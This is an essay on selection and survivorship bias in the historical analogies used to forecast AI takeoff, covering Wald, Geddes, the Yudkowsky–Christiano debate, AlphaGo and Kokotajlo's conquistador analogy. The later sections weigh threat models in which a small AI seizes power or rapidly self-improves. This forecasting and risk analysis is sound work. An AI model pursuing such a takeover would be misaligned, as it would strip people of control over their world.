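# Survivorship and selection bias in the historical analogies used for AI takeoff

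## How selection distorts an argument from history

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability and world-changing effects. People call it fast or slow depending on how long this takes, and their estimates range from days to decades. No completed takeoff exists to study, so forecasters look to earlier upheavals. They often cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the atomic bomb, the Industrial Revolution, the evolution of the human brain and the spread of electricity, some as evidence that the change will be sudden and others as evidence that it will be gradual.

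A historical analogy here is a past event that someone offers as evidence about how a future one will go. It usually relies on an unstated generalisation. A person who cites the Wright brothers to suggest that AI may surprise the experts treats powered flight as one member of a larger set, perhaps "machines that experts thought were far off", and expects AI to go the way members of that set usually go. The set is called the reference class, and the share of its members that had the outcome in question is the base rate. If 5 out of 100 comparable inventions arrived suddenly, the base rate of sudden arrival is 5%. A forecaster who knew nothing else would start from that figure and then adjust for whatever is special about AI.

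In practice, the forecaster rarely has all 100 inventions to consider and instead recalls a handful, most of them because they succeeded. Survivorship bias is the error of reasoning from cases that lasted or succeeded when the failures are missing from the sample.

### Wald's bombers

The standard illustration comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, the American military asks the mathematician Abraham Wald where to put extra armour on its bombers. The planes that come back have most of their holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so the officers want to armour the fuselage. Wald tells them to armour the engines, because the planes hit there are the ones that did not come back.

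Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, compared this story with the surviving documents and found very little evidence for its best parts. Wald did belong to the Statistical Research Group, a wartime team at Columbia University, and wrote eight memoranda on aircraft damage. Only one of them deals with the different sections of a plane, and none contains recommendations to the military. The memoranda were nearly lost. W. Allen Wallis, who had directed the group, found a box of its papers while moving house, and the analyst who sorted the box kept only Wald's. CNA, the research organisation that published them in 1980, notes that analysts had by then used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

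Casselman later softened his verdict. Wallis had written that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald reasoned from the missing planes. The statistician Stephen Stigler drew attention to those remarks in a 1989 letter to *Nature*, where he applied the same idea to trilobite fossils, and Casselman thinks this letter may be the source of the later retellings. Wallis's account is therefore decent evidence for the core of the story, but the scene with the officers is a reconstruction.

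Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, works through a hypothetical mission in which 400 planes leave and 359 return. Of the planes that return, 240 are undamaged and the other 119 have 202 hits in total. The engines make up 26.9% of a plane's surface but have only 19.3% of these hits, while the fuselage makes up 34.6% of the surface and has 38.6% of the hits.

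Wald begins with the plane as a whole. Suppose that a plane survives any single hit with the same probability *q*, however many it has already taken. Then the planes that return with two hits are a fraction *q*² of all the planes that took two hits, and dividing their number by *q*² puts the lost ones back. Doing this for every number of hits must recover the share of planes that the enemy hit at all. That share is 40%, if enemy fire accounts for every loss:

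$$\frac{0.170}{q} + \frac{0.072}{q^2} + \frac{0.030}{q^3} + \frac{0.025}{q^4} = 0.400$$

The solution is *q* = 0.85. For a particular part, Wald multiplies this figure by the part's share of the hits on returning planes and divides by the share it would have if every plane came home. For the engines:

$$0.85 \times \frac{0.193}{0.269} = 0.61$$

A plane therefore survives 61% of engine hits. The same sum for the fuselage gives 95%.

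The calculation requires two facts that can't be read off the returning planes: how many planes took off, and how hits are distributed over a plane before any losses. Wald assumes here that hits are distributed in proportion to area, having shown that the distribution can't be inferred from the survivors. If every hole on the returning planes is in one area, the guns may never have hit the other area, or every hit there may have been fatal, and the holes look identical in both cases. He suggested calculating the distribution from the dispersion of the guns, or firing dummy bullets and counting the hits.

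Arguments from history usually lack both facts. The count of departures in Wald's example is a simple sampling frame, a list drawn up without regard to outcome, from which an investigator takes cases. No such list exists of everyone who tried to build a flying machine or overthrow a kingdom, unless someone compiles one.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

An author can know about the failures and still leave them out. The political scientist Barbara Geddes criticized this practice in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). She called it selection on the dependent variable, the variable a study sets out to explain. A plainer name is selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they had the result one wants to explain or predict.

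Her clearest example concerns economic growth. Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries grew so fast kept studying the same few, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled organised labour during their fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes objected that studying only fast-growing countries can show what they have in common, but not whether slow-growing countries have it too.

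She scored labour repression in developing countries from 1, where unions are free and strikes are legal and fairly frequent, to 4, where the state bans or wholly controls unions, strikes hardly occur, or workers face severe violence. She then compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, the level of repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for only 7%, and more repression went with very slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones.

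A specialist on the region could have arrived at the East Asian result without picking countries for their growth. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year over the period, against 1.0% in Africa, so choosing by region came close to choosing by outcome. Choosing historical analogies by fame has the same effect. Even a writer who honestly tries to list "major inventions" or "notable conquests" has already filtered for success, since inventions are considered major mostly because they succeeded.

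Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accepted much of the general warning but disputed the demonstration. Cutting off the low outcomes normally makes a real relationship look weaker. In their illustration, the slope drops from 0.77 to 0.18 once the low scorers are removed. A relationship that looks *stronger* among the fast growers is therefore the opposite of what selection bias would normally produce. They suspected that it had more to do with the choice of comparison countries and the scoring of Argentina and Chile.

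Geddes described both errors. A statistician with data on only the five favourite countries would see no link between repression and growth and might wrongly dismiss it. Someone reading case studies of the same five sees a trait they all share and calls it a cause. The second error is the bigger concern for takeoff analogies, because hardly anyone analyses cases like Cortés and the Wright brothers statistically. People read the stories and notice what the heroes had in common.

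Both sides of this dispute see some use in studying successes. Studying a few striking cases closely is a good way to find out how something happened and to identify causes worth testing. Geddes holds that researchers must then test those causes on other cases, but Collier and Mahoney allow that studies of successes can at least help eliminate some explanations.

### Four separate faults

People now use "survivorship bias" loosely for almost any complaint about examples. At least four different things can go wrong, and it is useful to distinguish them because fixing one does little to fix the others.

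**Failures missing from the record.** Careful sampling does not solve this problem. Geddes imagines a sixteenth-century military innovation so important that states without it lost their wars and were absorbed by their neighbours. A random sample of eighteenth-century states would then give no sign of its importance, because every surviving state would have it. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, argue that even statistical studies covering every existing country have this problem, because the factor under study may have helped decide which countries exist. They treat it as related to selection on the outcome but distinct from it. The only real remedy is an independent source on the cases that disappeared, such as archives, patents or bankruptcy files. Sometimes no such source exists, as with observation selection effects, which arise because only some histories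 contain anyone to observe them.

**Cases picked for their outcome.** An author can leave out failures even when they are on record. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, complained that scholars of technology preferred to study successful innovations. Sceptics of AI risk can make the same mistake in the other direction by listing only technologies that caused needless alarm. Such lists include trains and printing presses but leave out airships, because the people who worried about airships were right. This is the easiest fault to fix, since the author only has to state a rule for inclusion and then use every case that meets it.

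Even when the cases are chosen fairly, the choice of measure or time window can distort the argument. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued from a history of inflation in Chile that rival groups would eventually learn that pushing prices up was futile. His figures ended in 1961. Inflation had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961, which looked like learning, but the following decade showed no such learning. Collier and Mahoney reply that stopping where the data stop creates a risk of error without pushing the error in any particular direction, so "bias" is the wrong word for it. That seems right for an author who had no choice of end date, but less so for an advocate who has seen the whole curve and can also choose whether to judge a technology's "jump" by speed, cost, range or number in use.

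**A list of failures too unlike the case at hand.** People correcting the other three faults are most prone to this one, and Geddes's critics accused her of it. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had used the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions to argue that foreign military pressure helps set off social revolutions where landowners are independent and villages govern themselves. Geddes found nine Latin American countries with those features and checked what happened after they lost a war and were invaded or lost territory. Seven such defeats led to no revolution within twenty years, and two revolutions happened without a defeat. Only Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had its revolution in 1952, fitted the theory.

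Collier and Mahoney point out, however, that Skocpol had limited her argument to wealthy, politically ambitious agrarian states with no colonial past, and had expressly excluded the Mexican and Bolivian revolutions that Geddes counted. On that reading, the seven failures fall outside Skocpol's theory. Geddes could answer that those countries had the features Skocpol's mechanism requires, and that a theory excluding every awkward case explains little. Counting cases cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about which cases to count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it is acute for AI because any past case differs from AI in a great many ways.

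### How far citation can move a rate

Simple algebra shows how much damage the first two faults can do. Let *s* be the share of attempts that succeed. Let *a* be the probability that a success gets cited, and *b* the probability that a failure does. Then the share of successes among the cited cases is

$$\frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)b}$$

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed and 950 fail, and that writers cite half of the successes and one in a hundred of the failures, which makes *a*/*b* equal to 50. They will cite 25 successes and, on average, 9.5 failures. Even if they describe every case truthfully, about 72% of the cases a reader sees will be successes, compared with 5% of all attempts.

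Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters. It multiplies the odds: the true odds of success are 1 to 19, and citation raises them fifty-fold to about 2.6 to 1. Running the formula backwards therefore means dividing the odds by the same ratio. If *c* is the share of successes among the cited cases, the true rate is

$$s = \frac{c}{c + (1-c)(a/b)}$$

With *c* at 72% and the ratio at 50, this returns the original 5%. It is a cousin of Wald's correction, which also divides what came back by its chance of coming back. It has the same weakness too, because the ratio has to come from somewhere other than the cited cases. A reader who sees 72% successes and has to guess the ratio could defend very different answers:

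| Successes cited this many times as readily as failures (*a*/*b*) | True success rate when 72% of cited cases are successes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 2.5 | 51% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 200 | 1% |

The row for 2.5 is close to a real case in which investigators could measure the ratio. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of unpublished and selectively published trials, gives figures from Turner and colleagues' comparison of journal articles on antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The files served as the sampling frame because they covered the trials whether or not anyone published them. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, of which 37 were published, and 36 negative or questionable, of which 14 were published. The ratio of the two publication rates is therefore about 2.5. Selection alone would raise the share of positive trials from 51%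 of all the trials to 73% of the published ones.

Readers of the journals saw 94%. The rest of the gap arose because 11 of the 14 unfavourable trials that were published conveyed a positive outcome. The formula assumes that every listed case is classified correctly, but histories of invention can easily make the same kind of error, such as when textbooks present a machine that barely worked as a triumph. Medicine also has a regulator that keeps records of unpublished trials, and even there successes were only two and a half times as likely as failures to be published. For inventors and adventurers over several centuries, the ratio could easily be much larger, though any particular figure, including the 50 used above, is an assumption.

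Running the formula backwards fails when the list contains no failures. If *c* is 100%, the estimated true rate is also 100% whatever the ratio, which is plainly absurd. It is more useful to calculate how likely such a list would be if success were rare. If the true rate is 5% and the ratio is 50, six cited cases drawn independently would all be successes about one time in seven. If the ratio is 500, they would all be successes about four times in five. A list of six famous successes is therefore weak evidence that success is common.

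### What one example can establish

A single true example is still enough to show that something is possible. The conquistadors are a counterexample to the claim that a few hundred soldiers could never help bring down an empire, however many other expeditions failed. The only questions are whether the story is accurate and whether the feature that made the outcome possible then could be present in the new case.

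Showing that something is likely, and not just possible, requires knowing how many times it could have happened as well as how many times it did. Many takeoff arguments move from "possible" to "likely" without adding any evidence. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen ways in which a superintelligent AI could go wrong with historical cases where a similar pattern caused serious harm. Its stated purpose is to answer people who dismiss such worries as fearmongering, and a list of real harms does answer them. But every case was included because harm occurred, so a reader cannot learn from the list how often the same patterns end harmlessly.

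The denominator also has to fit the question. Suppose each attempt at some invention has a 5% chance of success and a hundred teams try independently. Any one team will probably fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99%. A low success rate per attempt is therefore a poor reason to doubt that the invention will be made.

Selecting for failures can mislead as badly as ignoring them. The formula works in both directions. If half of all attempts succeed and a sceptic cites failures ten times as readily as successes, only 9% of the cited cases will be successes. Padding the list with weak attempts has a similar effect and is harder to spot. Suppose ten of forty well-equipped attempts at some feat succeed, a rate of 25%. Adding 160 failed attempts by people without money or a workable design lowers the rate to 5%. Both figures are accurate, but the first describes serious contenders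 and the second describes everyone who tried. A forecaster has to decide which group the new case resembles before seeing which figure is more convenient. Any standard of seriousness used to exclude failures must also apply to successes, including those that looked hopeless beforehand.

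## The comparisons that recur in takeoff debates

Many comparisons people use for AI takeoff go back to two long arguments. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. In September 2021 Yudkowsky argued about it again in a chat room with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Several others joined in, including Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for a charitable funder.

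Hanson treated AI as the next in a short series of changes, after farming and industry, that each made the whole economy grow faster. He expected many firms to share in the gains. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve its own design until it was far ahead of everyone else. He cited human evolution as a precedent, because modest changes to an ape's brain eventually led to spacecraft. By 2021 he thought events had gone further in his direction than he had predicted, and he counted this as an error.

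Later writers added more comparisons. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about the conquistadors in 2020, as did Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. The table's last column shows whether a writer offers the case as proof that something can happen or as evidence of how often it does.

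| Comparison | Who uses it | For what conclusion | Possibility or frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Yudkowsky, 2008 and 2021 | A small change in design can bring a huge jump in ability | Possibility |
| Farming and industry | Hanson, 2008 | The whole economy speeds up, and no single project takes over | Frequency, from very few cases |
| The atomic bomb | Yudkowsky, 2021 | Results can change abruptly at a threshold | Possibility |
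| The Wright brothers' aeroplane | Yudkowsky, 2021 | A breakthrough can come from outside the main line of investment | Both |
| The Wright brothers' aeroplane | Christiano and Cotra, 2021 | First versions work too badly to matter for years | Frequency |
| Computers, cars, trains, solar panels | Christiano, 2021 | AI will improve gradually | Frequency |
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | Yudkowsky, 2021 | Jumps take experts by surprise | Both |
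| AlphaGo | Christiano, 2021 | Jumps happen where few people have worked | Frequency |
| Bitcoin | Yudkowsky, 2021 | A forerunner with nearly all the same ideas may have almost no impact | Both |
| The conquistadors | Kokotajlo, 2020; Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | A small force can bring down a much larger society | Possibility |
| Electricity | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Economies take decades to absorb a new technology | Frequency |

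Yudkowsky sometimes made claims about frequency as well as possibility. He said that technical advances "very very often" come from places where few people had invested, and supported this with a handful of famous surprises. He partly conceded the selection problem, remarking that his picture of technological history might reflect "a selective focus of history on the more interesting cases".

Christiano's list also has a selection problem, because every industry on it succeeded. This matters little if the question is how fast successful technologies improve. A more serious worry is that people tend to chart industries that improve steadily. Yudkowsky complained that anyone who likes smooth graphs can find some. Christiano replied that he and others had looked at every example they could find, and asked for a technology other than nuclear weapons that had made the kind of leap Yudkowsky expected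 from AI.

### Why Christiano expects gradual change

Christiano had set out his position in a 2018 essay, which defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the recent rate of 3% or 4%, doubling takes around twenty years, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an enormous upheaval.

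His basic argument is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one. That AI would already be worth a lot of money, so people would have paid for it and used it. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train one that would transform the world, and profited in the meantime. He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. A system that could reach vastly superhuman ability in a day should appear years after one that would have needed a month.

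This assumes that performance rises without big leaps. Christiano believes it does because a technology attracts money and people once it becomes important, and they use up the easy improvements. Progress then consists of many small contributions, which average out. When only a few people have tried to improve something, easy improvements remain and one clever idea can make a large difference. He therefore expects large jumps mostly in technologies that don't yet matter much, and he thought AI was already turning into an ordinary, heavily funded industry.

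The researcher Carl Shulman argued that AI that helps build better AI could accelerate progress dramatically without any sudden breakthrough in algorithms. Someone who also predicts such a breakthrough at the same moment adds a second rare event that the scenario does not need, and should give the scenario a lower probability.

The fastest takeoff that Christiano considered plausible is still very fast. In it, the output of AI doubles once a year for several years under human direction. AI then takes over the research, and the next doublings take six months, three months and so on. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the later doublings together fit into a single year:

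$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 12 \text{ months}$$

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about the final stage than about the years before it. Christiano expected AI to be earning trillions of dollars by the final stage, while Yudkowsky thought the economy might look fairly normal until very near the end.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but denied that its effect would be only slightly smaller. His favourite illustration was a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons. If each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the last, then after *n* generations the original number is multiplied by *k*ⁿ. Raising *k* from 0.999 to 1.001 is a tiny change in the design, but after 10,000 generations a reactor with the lower value has about 0.005% of its original neutrons, and one with the higher value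 has about 22,000 times its original number. The nearly working reactor of an hour earlier could always be called a precursor, but it would have produced almost no power.

He thought intelligence had behaved similarly. Chimpanzees share most of the machinery of the human brain but have less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. He also asked for an example of a cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions. These examples show that Christiano's step from "nearly the same design" to "nearly the same impact" can fail, but not how often it does.

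Yudkowsky had a separate reason to doubt that AI would make much money while it was still improving. He thought much of the economy was closed to useful inventions. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day but then wait far longer for permission to sell it, and a car that drives itself well in 99% of situations is almost worthless under current rules. AI could therefore improve for years with little economic effect, until it became capable enough to get around these obstacles. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, semiconductors and data centres leave plenty of room for growth, and that at least one country would probably be willing to build them.

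Yudkowsky objected more generally that smooth trends are too easy to find in hindsight. "Trend lines permit anything," he said, because someone looking back can pick, from many measures, one whose trend pointed to what happened.

Yudkowsky gave the example of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who extrapolated the falling price of computing in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated that a humanlike mind would need ten trillion operations a second. If prices kept falling at the same pace, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky praised the forecast of computing power, but took the book to imply human-level AI by about 2010, which did not happen. Christiano read the same pages as forecasting human-level AI around 2030, and noted that if Yudkowsky's own expectations were right, Moravec would be one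 of the most accurate forecasters of his time. Yudkowsky thought this showed the problem, since later readers could choose whichever threshold made the forecast look good.

Cotra described a rule that limits this freedom. Christiano expects smooth progress only in measures that many people are working hard to improve. For aircraft, something like the cost of carrying a passenger one mile would qualify, but the height a machine can fly would not if hardly anyone was trying to raise it. The Wright brothers' first flight was not an exception to smooth progress under this rule, because it did not immediately change the cost of travel. A forecaster can apply the rule before knowing how things turn out.

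It is harder to apply to AI as a whole. Christiano suggested tracking the computing power required for a given task, or the money AI earns in a given field. Yudkowsky doubted that either would reveal the kind of progress he feared, and said he did not know what to put on the vertical axis.

### The dispute over AlphaGo

Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to comparing numbers when they discussed AlphaGo, a program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built to play the board game Go. AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui in 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Yudkowsky treated it as a jump that had caught believers in gradual progress off guard, while Christiano thought it was much closer to the trend than people remembered.

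The gap between two Go players can be measured by how many extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. According to a record that predated AlphaGo, Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year since 1980. The best programs of 2012 played like strong amateurs. By DeepMind's figures, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones better, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to extra computing power. The trend predicted an improvement of about four stones, so AlphaGo roughly matched it.

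Yudkowsky distrusted the use of stones as a unit, suspecting that somebody had tried different measures until one made the record look predictable. He wondered how a history of chess programs would look measured in pawns. Christiano explained that he was using "stone" as shorthand for a fixed gap in Elo ratings, which chess players use to score their results, and that the graph dated from 2014. DeepMind equated one stone with 230 Elo points, a lead that should win about 79% of games.

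DeepMind's later programs improved much further, and here Christiano's estimate moved a long way. He began by calling them about six years ahead of schedule, or five ahead of the nearest competitor. He then worked it out in Elo points. The best of them stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and earlier programs had gained around 200 points a year:

$$\frac{3200}{200} = 16 \text{ years of progress}$$

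DeepMind had delivered this in about five years, 11 years ahead. Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware and a little more because programs that play against themselves tend to get inflated ratings. He settled on about ten years, and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

Christiano's estimate had roughly doubled in one conversation, though both men were looking at the same public data. That lends some support to Yudkowsky's complaint about how much room these measurements leave for interpretation. In Christiano's favour, he used an older trend and revised his estimate against his own side. On these figures, programs beat the best humans roughly when the trend predicted, and the large discontinuity was in how far the programs surpassed them.

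Yudkowsky put more weight on what people had said beforehand. He could not remember anyone in AI saying, a year before AlphaGo, that a program was about to beat the professionals. "Superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had given it only a 20% chance against Lee. He asked why hardly anyone had predicted a win if it was so clear from the graphs, and whether Christiano had done so at the time. Christiano offered to search his old comments. But Yudkowsky had not disagreed with the 20% himself, and events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The episode is stronger evidence that forecasters overlooked a trend than that no trend existed.

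Christiano could also explain the jump he conceded. Individual programmers had written most of the earlier Go programs before a large laboratory arrived with far more money. His theory predicts a leap in a neglected field, and he saw no reason to expect another one in an industry that had already spent a trillion dollars on research.

But whether Go counts as neglected depends on how one defines the field. Few people were building Go programs, but companies were spending billions on better software. Yudkowsky argued that the decisive AI project could likewise be a small team working on something odd at the edge of a trillion-dollar industry, and that the rest of the spending would not prevent a jump. Christiano's rule about crowded fields therefore has its own reference class problem, because it gives a firm prediction only after someone has decided what the field is.

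AlphaGo lost a game in its match against Lee, and programs had taken decades to improve from amateur to champion. Yudkowsky called this the strongest argument for a relatively slow takeoff, though it worked against his own position.

### Reference class tennis

Christiano remarked that he thought AI resembled almost every technology of the past few centuries, while Yudkowsky compared it to nuclear weapons. He then guessed that Yudkowsky saw sudden change as the normal pattern and slow takeoff as the strange exception. Cotra similarly observed that each of them believed both evolution and the history of technology supported his view.

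Yudkowsky calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". One person answers a comparison with another, and the other person responds with a third. Neither he nor Christiano learned anything about AI from a short example in their 2021 discussion. Shares were falling on news about Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property developer that Yudkowsky had been reading about for weeks. He asked why anyone should expect investors to react early and smoothly to AI when they could not do so with a single developer. Christiano found that the market had dropped 1.5% since Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the larger swings closer to Evergrande.

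He had used the term years earlier, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI might work as a tool, much as Google Maps suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Yudkowsky named three marks of the game:

- Many reference classes are available, and each player has a different favourite.
- The new case is less like the past cases than they are like one another, or the player has picked the past cases for their outcome.
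- The player presents the comparison as a reason to stop arguing, on the grounds that "it always happens like that".

The second of these includes selection on the outcome. The third is a complaint about manners as much as logic, and Yudkowsky said Karnofsky had shown only slight traces of it. He thought Hanson had been worse, because Hanson combined his comparisons with a claim that examining the details of AI was itself bad reasoning.

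He took an early example from Plato's *Phaedo*. Socrates observes that the larger comes from the smaller, waking comes from sleeping, and opposites in general arise from each other. Since death is the opposite of life, Socrates concludes that the living must come from the dead and that souls must exist somewhere in between. His list of examples is long and everybody agrees with each of them, but no number of such examples can show that death belongs on the list.

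A critic in the same discussion replied that anyone who insists on reasoning about AI from its details has implicitly chosen a reference class too, that of things best understood this way. The critic added that people who reason from details also have a record, often a poor one. Yudkowsky answered that calling this a reference class was like calling baldness a hair colour. The critic was right that detailed reasoning can be tested against its record, but a list of past events does not become relevant just because the alternative is unreliable.

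Yudkowsky also noted that much depends on which view is treated as the default. He complained that Christiano, in his 2018 essay, assumed smooth progress from the start, found possible weaknesses in each argument for a jump, and then returned to smooth progress as if he had established it. Someone could write the same kind of essay with fast takeoff as the default. But Christiano did give a reason for his default, the effect of money and competition, and an essay that started from fast takeoff would need a reason too.

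### What counts as an "outside view"

Psychologists introduced the term "outside view" for forecasting a project from how a class of similar projects turned out, ignoring the project's own details. Someone planning a kitchen renovation, for instance, would ask how long other kitchen renovations took before thinking about their own. The "inside view" starts from the details of the project.

People who discuss AI now use "outside view" much more loosely, as Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). The things he had heard people call an outside view included counting cases in a reference class, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His list of "inside views" was just as mixed, and Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both lists.

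Kokotajlo roughly estimated that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. The method's good reputation rests on research into reference classes and forecasting tournaments, so a person who feels that AI takeover sounds far-fetched can call that feeling an outside view and gain credibility from studies that tested something else. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the phrases "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the actual method. He didn't object to the methods themselves, and said that he loved reference classes.

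He also separated reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that standard, most of the entries in the table above are analogies. Yudkowsky made the same distinction. In his example, a good forecaster might extend a twenty-year linear trend by five years and then adjust. He contrasted this with choosing five historical events that all ended the same way and announcing that a sixth will too. Someone who does this has no count of the events that ended differently.

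The looser usage of "outside view" has persisted. In January 2026 a reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ended by comparing advanced AI to the internet, nuclear energy and biotechnology, and called this the outside view. A reader objected that it was just one analogy with a respectable label. The reviewer accepted that the conclusion was probably the weakest part of the review.

A critical review posted beneath Kokotajlo's essay defended the phrase "outside view". The reviewer had often made better predictions by remembering to take an outside view, and thought many of the uses listed in the essay were legitimate. The reviewer also argued that people misuse "truth" and "capitalism", yet nobody proposes to abolish those words. "Taboo the outside view" had itself become an unhelpful slogan in conversations, the reviewer thought, and it would be better to ask people which method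 they meant. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger advice. He thought the disagreement depended on how the ban worked in practice, and suggested a poll. Another reader kept the terms "outside view" and "inside view" to distinguish looking for patterns in past events from explaining how something works.

A more modest case for comparisons is that they provide a starting point. Christiano called trend extrapolation the best first test of whether a forecast is likely to be right, and superforecasters begin with a base rate before adjusting it. The size of the adjustment can matter far more than the starting point. Suppose that large jumps occur in 5% of comparable technologies. Evidence about AI that is ten times as likely to appear if a jump is coming as if one is not raises the probability to 34%, and evidence a hundred times as likely raises it to 84%. Christiano could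 therefore be right that jumps are rare even if Yudkowsky was right to expect one in AI.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, pressed this point in the 2021 discussion. He imagined two universes, one in which some undiscovered algorithm can do human-level science with few resources and one without such an algorithm. He saw no reason to expect bridges or steamships to have improved differently in the two universes, so their history would be poor evidence of which one we live in. He wanted to examine instead the effect that humans had on the world and how intelligent existing language models already were.

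Cotra answered that AI and bridges are alike in a relevant way because people try hard to improve both, so the historical record can show how often such effort produces a sudden large gain. Shulman added that past discoveries, including those in computer science, had rarely brought huge advances all at once. He also thought Bensinger's preferred evidence supported the opposite conclusion, because the history of the human brain gives no strong sign of a single breakthrough in design, and AI had taken decades to pass through the human range in many of the skills that researchers worked on. They never settled how much this evidence should change a forecast, though Yudkowsky and Christiano later agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

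## Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque, and the expeditions that failed

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. A little over two years later he controlled Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro led 168 soldiers into the Inca empire, which was larger, and captured its emperor, Atahualpa, at their first meeting. Some twenty years before that, Afonso de Albuquerque began seizing the main trading ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

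Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, offered these three campaigns as evidence about AI. He was answering people who thought that nobody could take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined. He concluded that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, only slightly better technology and cunning than its enemies, very little knowledge of the place it is invading, and members who are fighting among themselves. He therefore thought that a takeover by a small AI was less far-fetched than people sometimes assume.

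Kokotajlo attributed the conquests to technology and to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he thought came from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés's tactic of taking an emperor hostage, while the Incas had never met anyone like him. Kokotajlo doubted that equipment alone would have been enough. He asked whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his weapons, trained them and sailed home. He also warned that he was not a historian and that three old campaigns prove nothing about AI.

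### The charge of cherry-picking

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had selected rare successes, and rejected it in a short section of the essay. He wrote that great conquerors appear throughout history, but three from the same small region in the same few decades can hardly be a coincidence. He also denied that the conquistadors had failed often and succeeded only occasionally. He pointed out that no American empire was larger than the two that fell, and that the Portuguese had no other region like the Indian Ocean where they could have failed.

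His last argument was that a prediction of his had come true. When he began writing, he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro. He guessed that somebody else must have done something similar at around the same time, went looking, and found Albuquerque that morning.

The prediction is evidence against the explanation that Cortés and Pizarro were just two exceptionally lucky or gifted men, because a third conqueror from the same part of Europe would then have been a surprise. But it can't show how often such expeditions succeeded, because someone searching for successes would find much the same thing whether failures were rare or common.

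If 20 expeditions each had a 25% chance of success, the probability of at least three successes would be 91%. If 100 expeditions each had a 5% chance, it would be 88%. Someone looking for three successes would very probably find them in either case, even though the success rate is five times as high in the first. To learn about the rate, Kokotajlo would have had to choose expeditions without knowing how they ended, for instance by taking every third name from a list of captains.

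The definition of "success" was also broadened to fit the cases found, since Albuquerque captured ports but did not overthrow an empire. And if Pizarro learned from Cortés's success, as the essay itself argues, the two successes were not independent.

### The expeditions that failed

Many attempts failed. Two years before Cortés, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba sailed from Cuba to the Yucatán peninsula with about 110 men, mainly to explore and take slaves. Maya fighters killed around half of them at Champotón, and Córdoba died of his wounds soon after he got home.

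Successive expeditions to what is now the south-eastern United States failed. In 1526 Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón took about 600 colonists to the coast of Georgia or South Carolina. Hunger, disease, mutiny and a revolt by enslaved Africans ended the colony within months. Ayllón died there, and only about 150 people returned. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had once sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. He lost touch with his ships, and the survivors built boats and tried to follow the coast to Mexico. Only four of the men who marched inland reached Spanish territory, eight years later.

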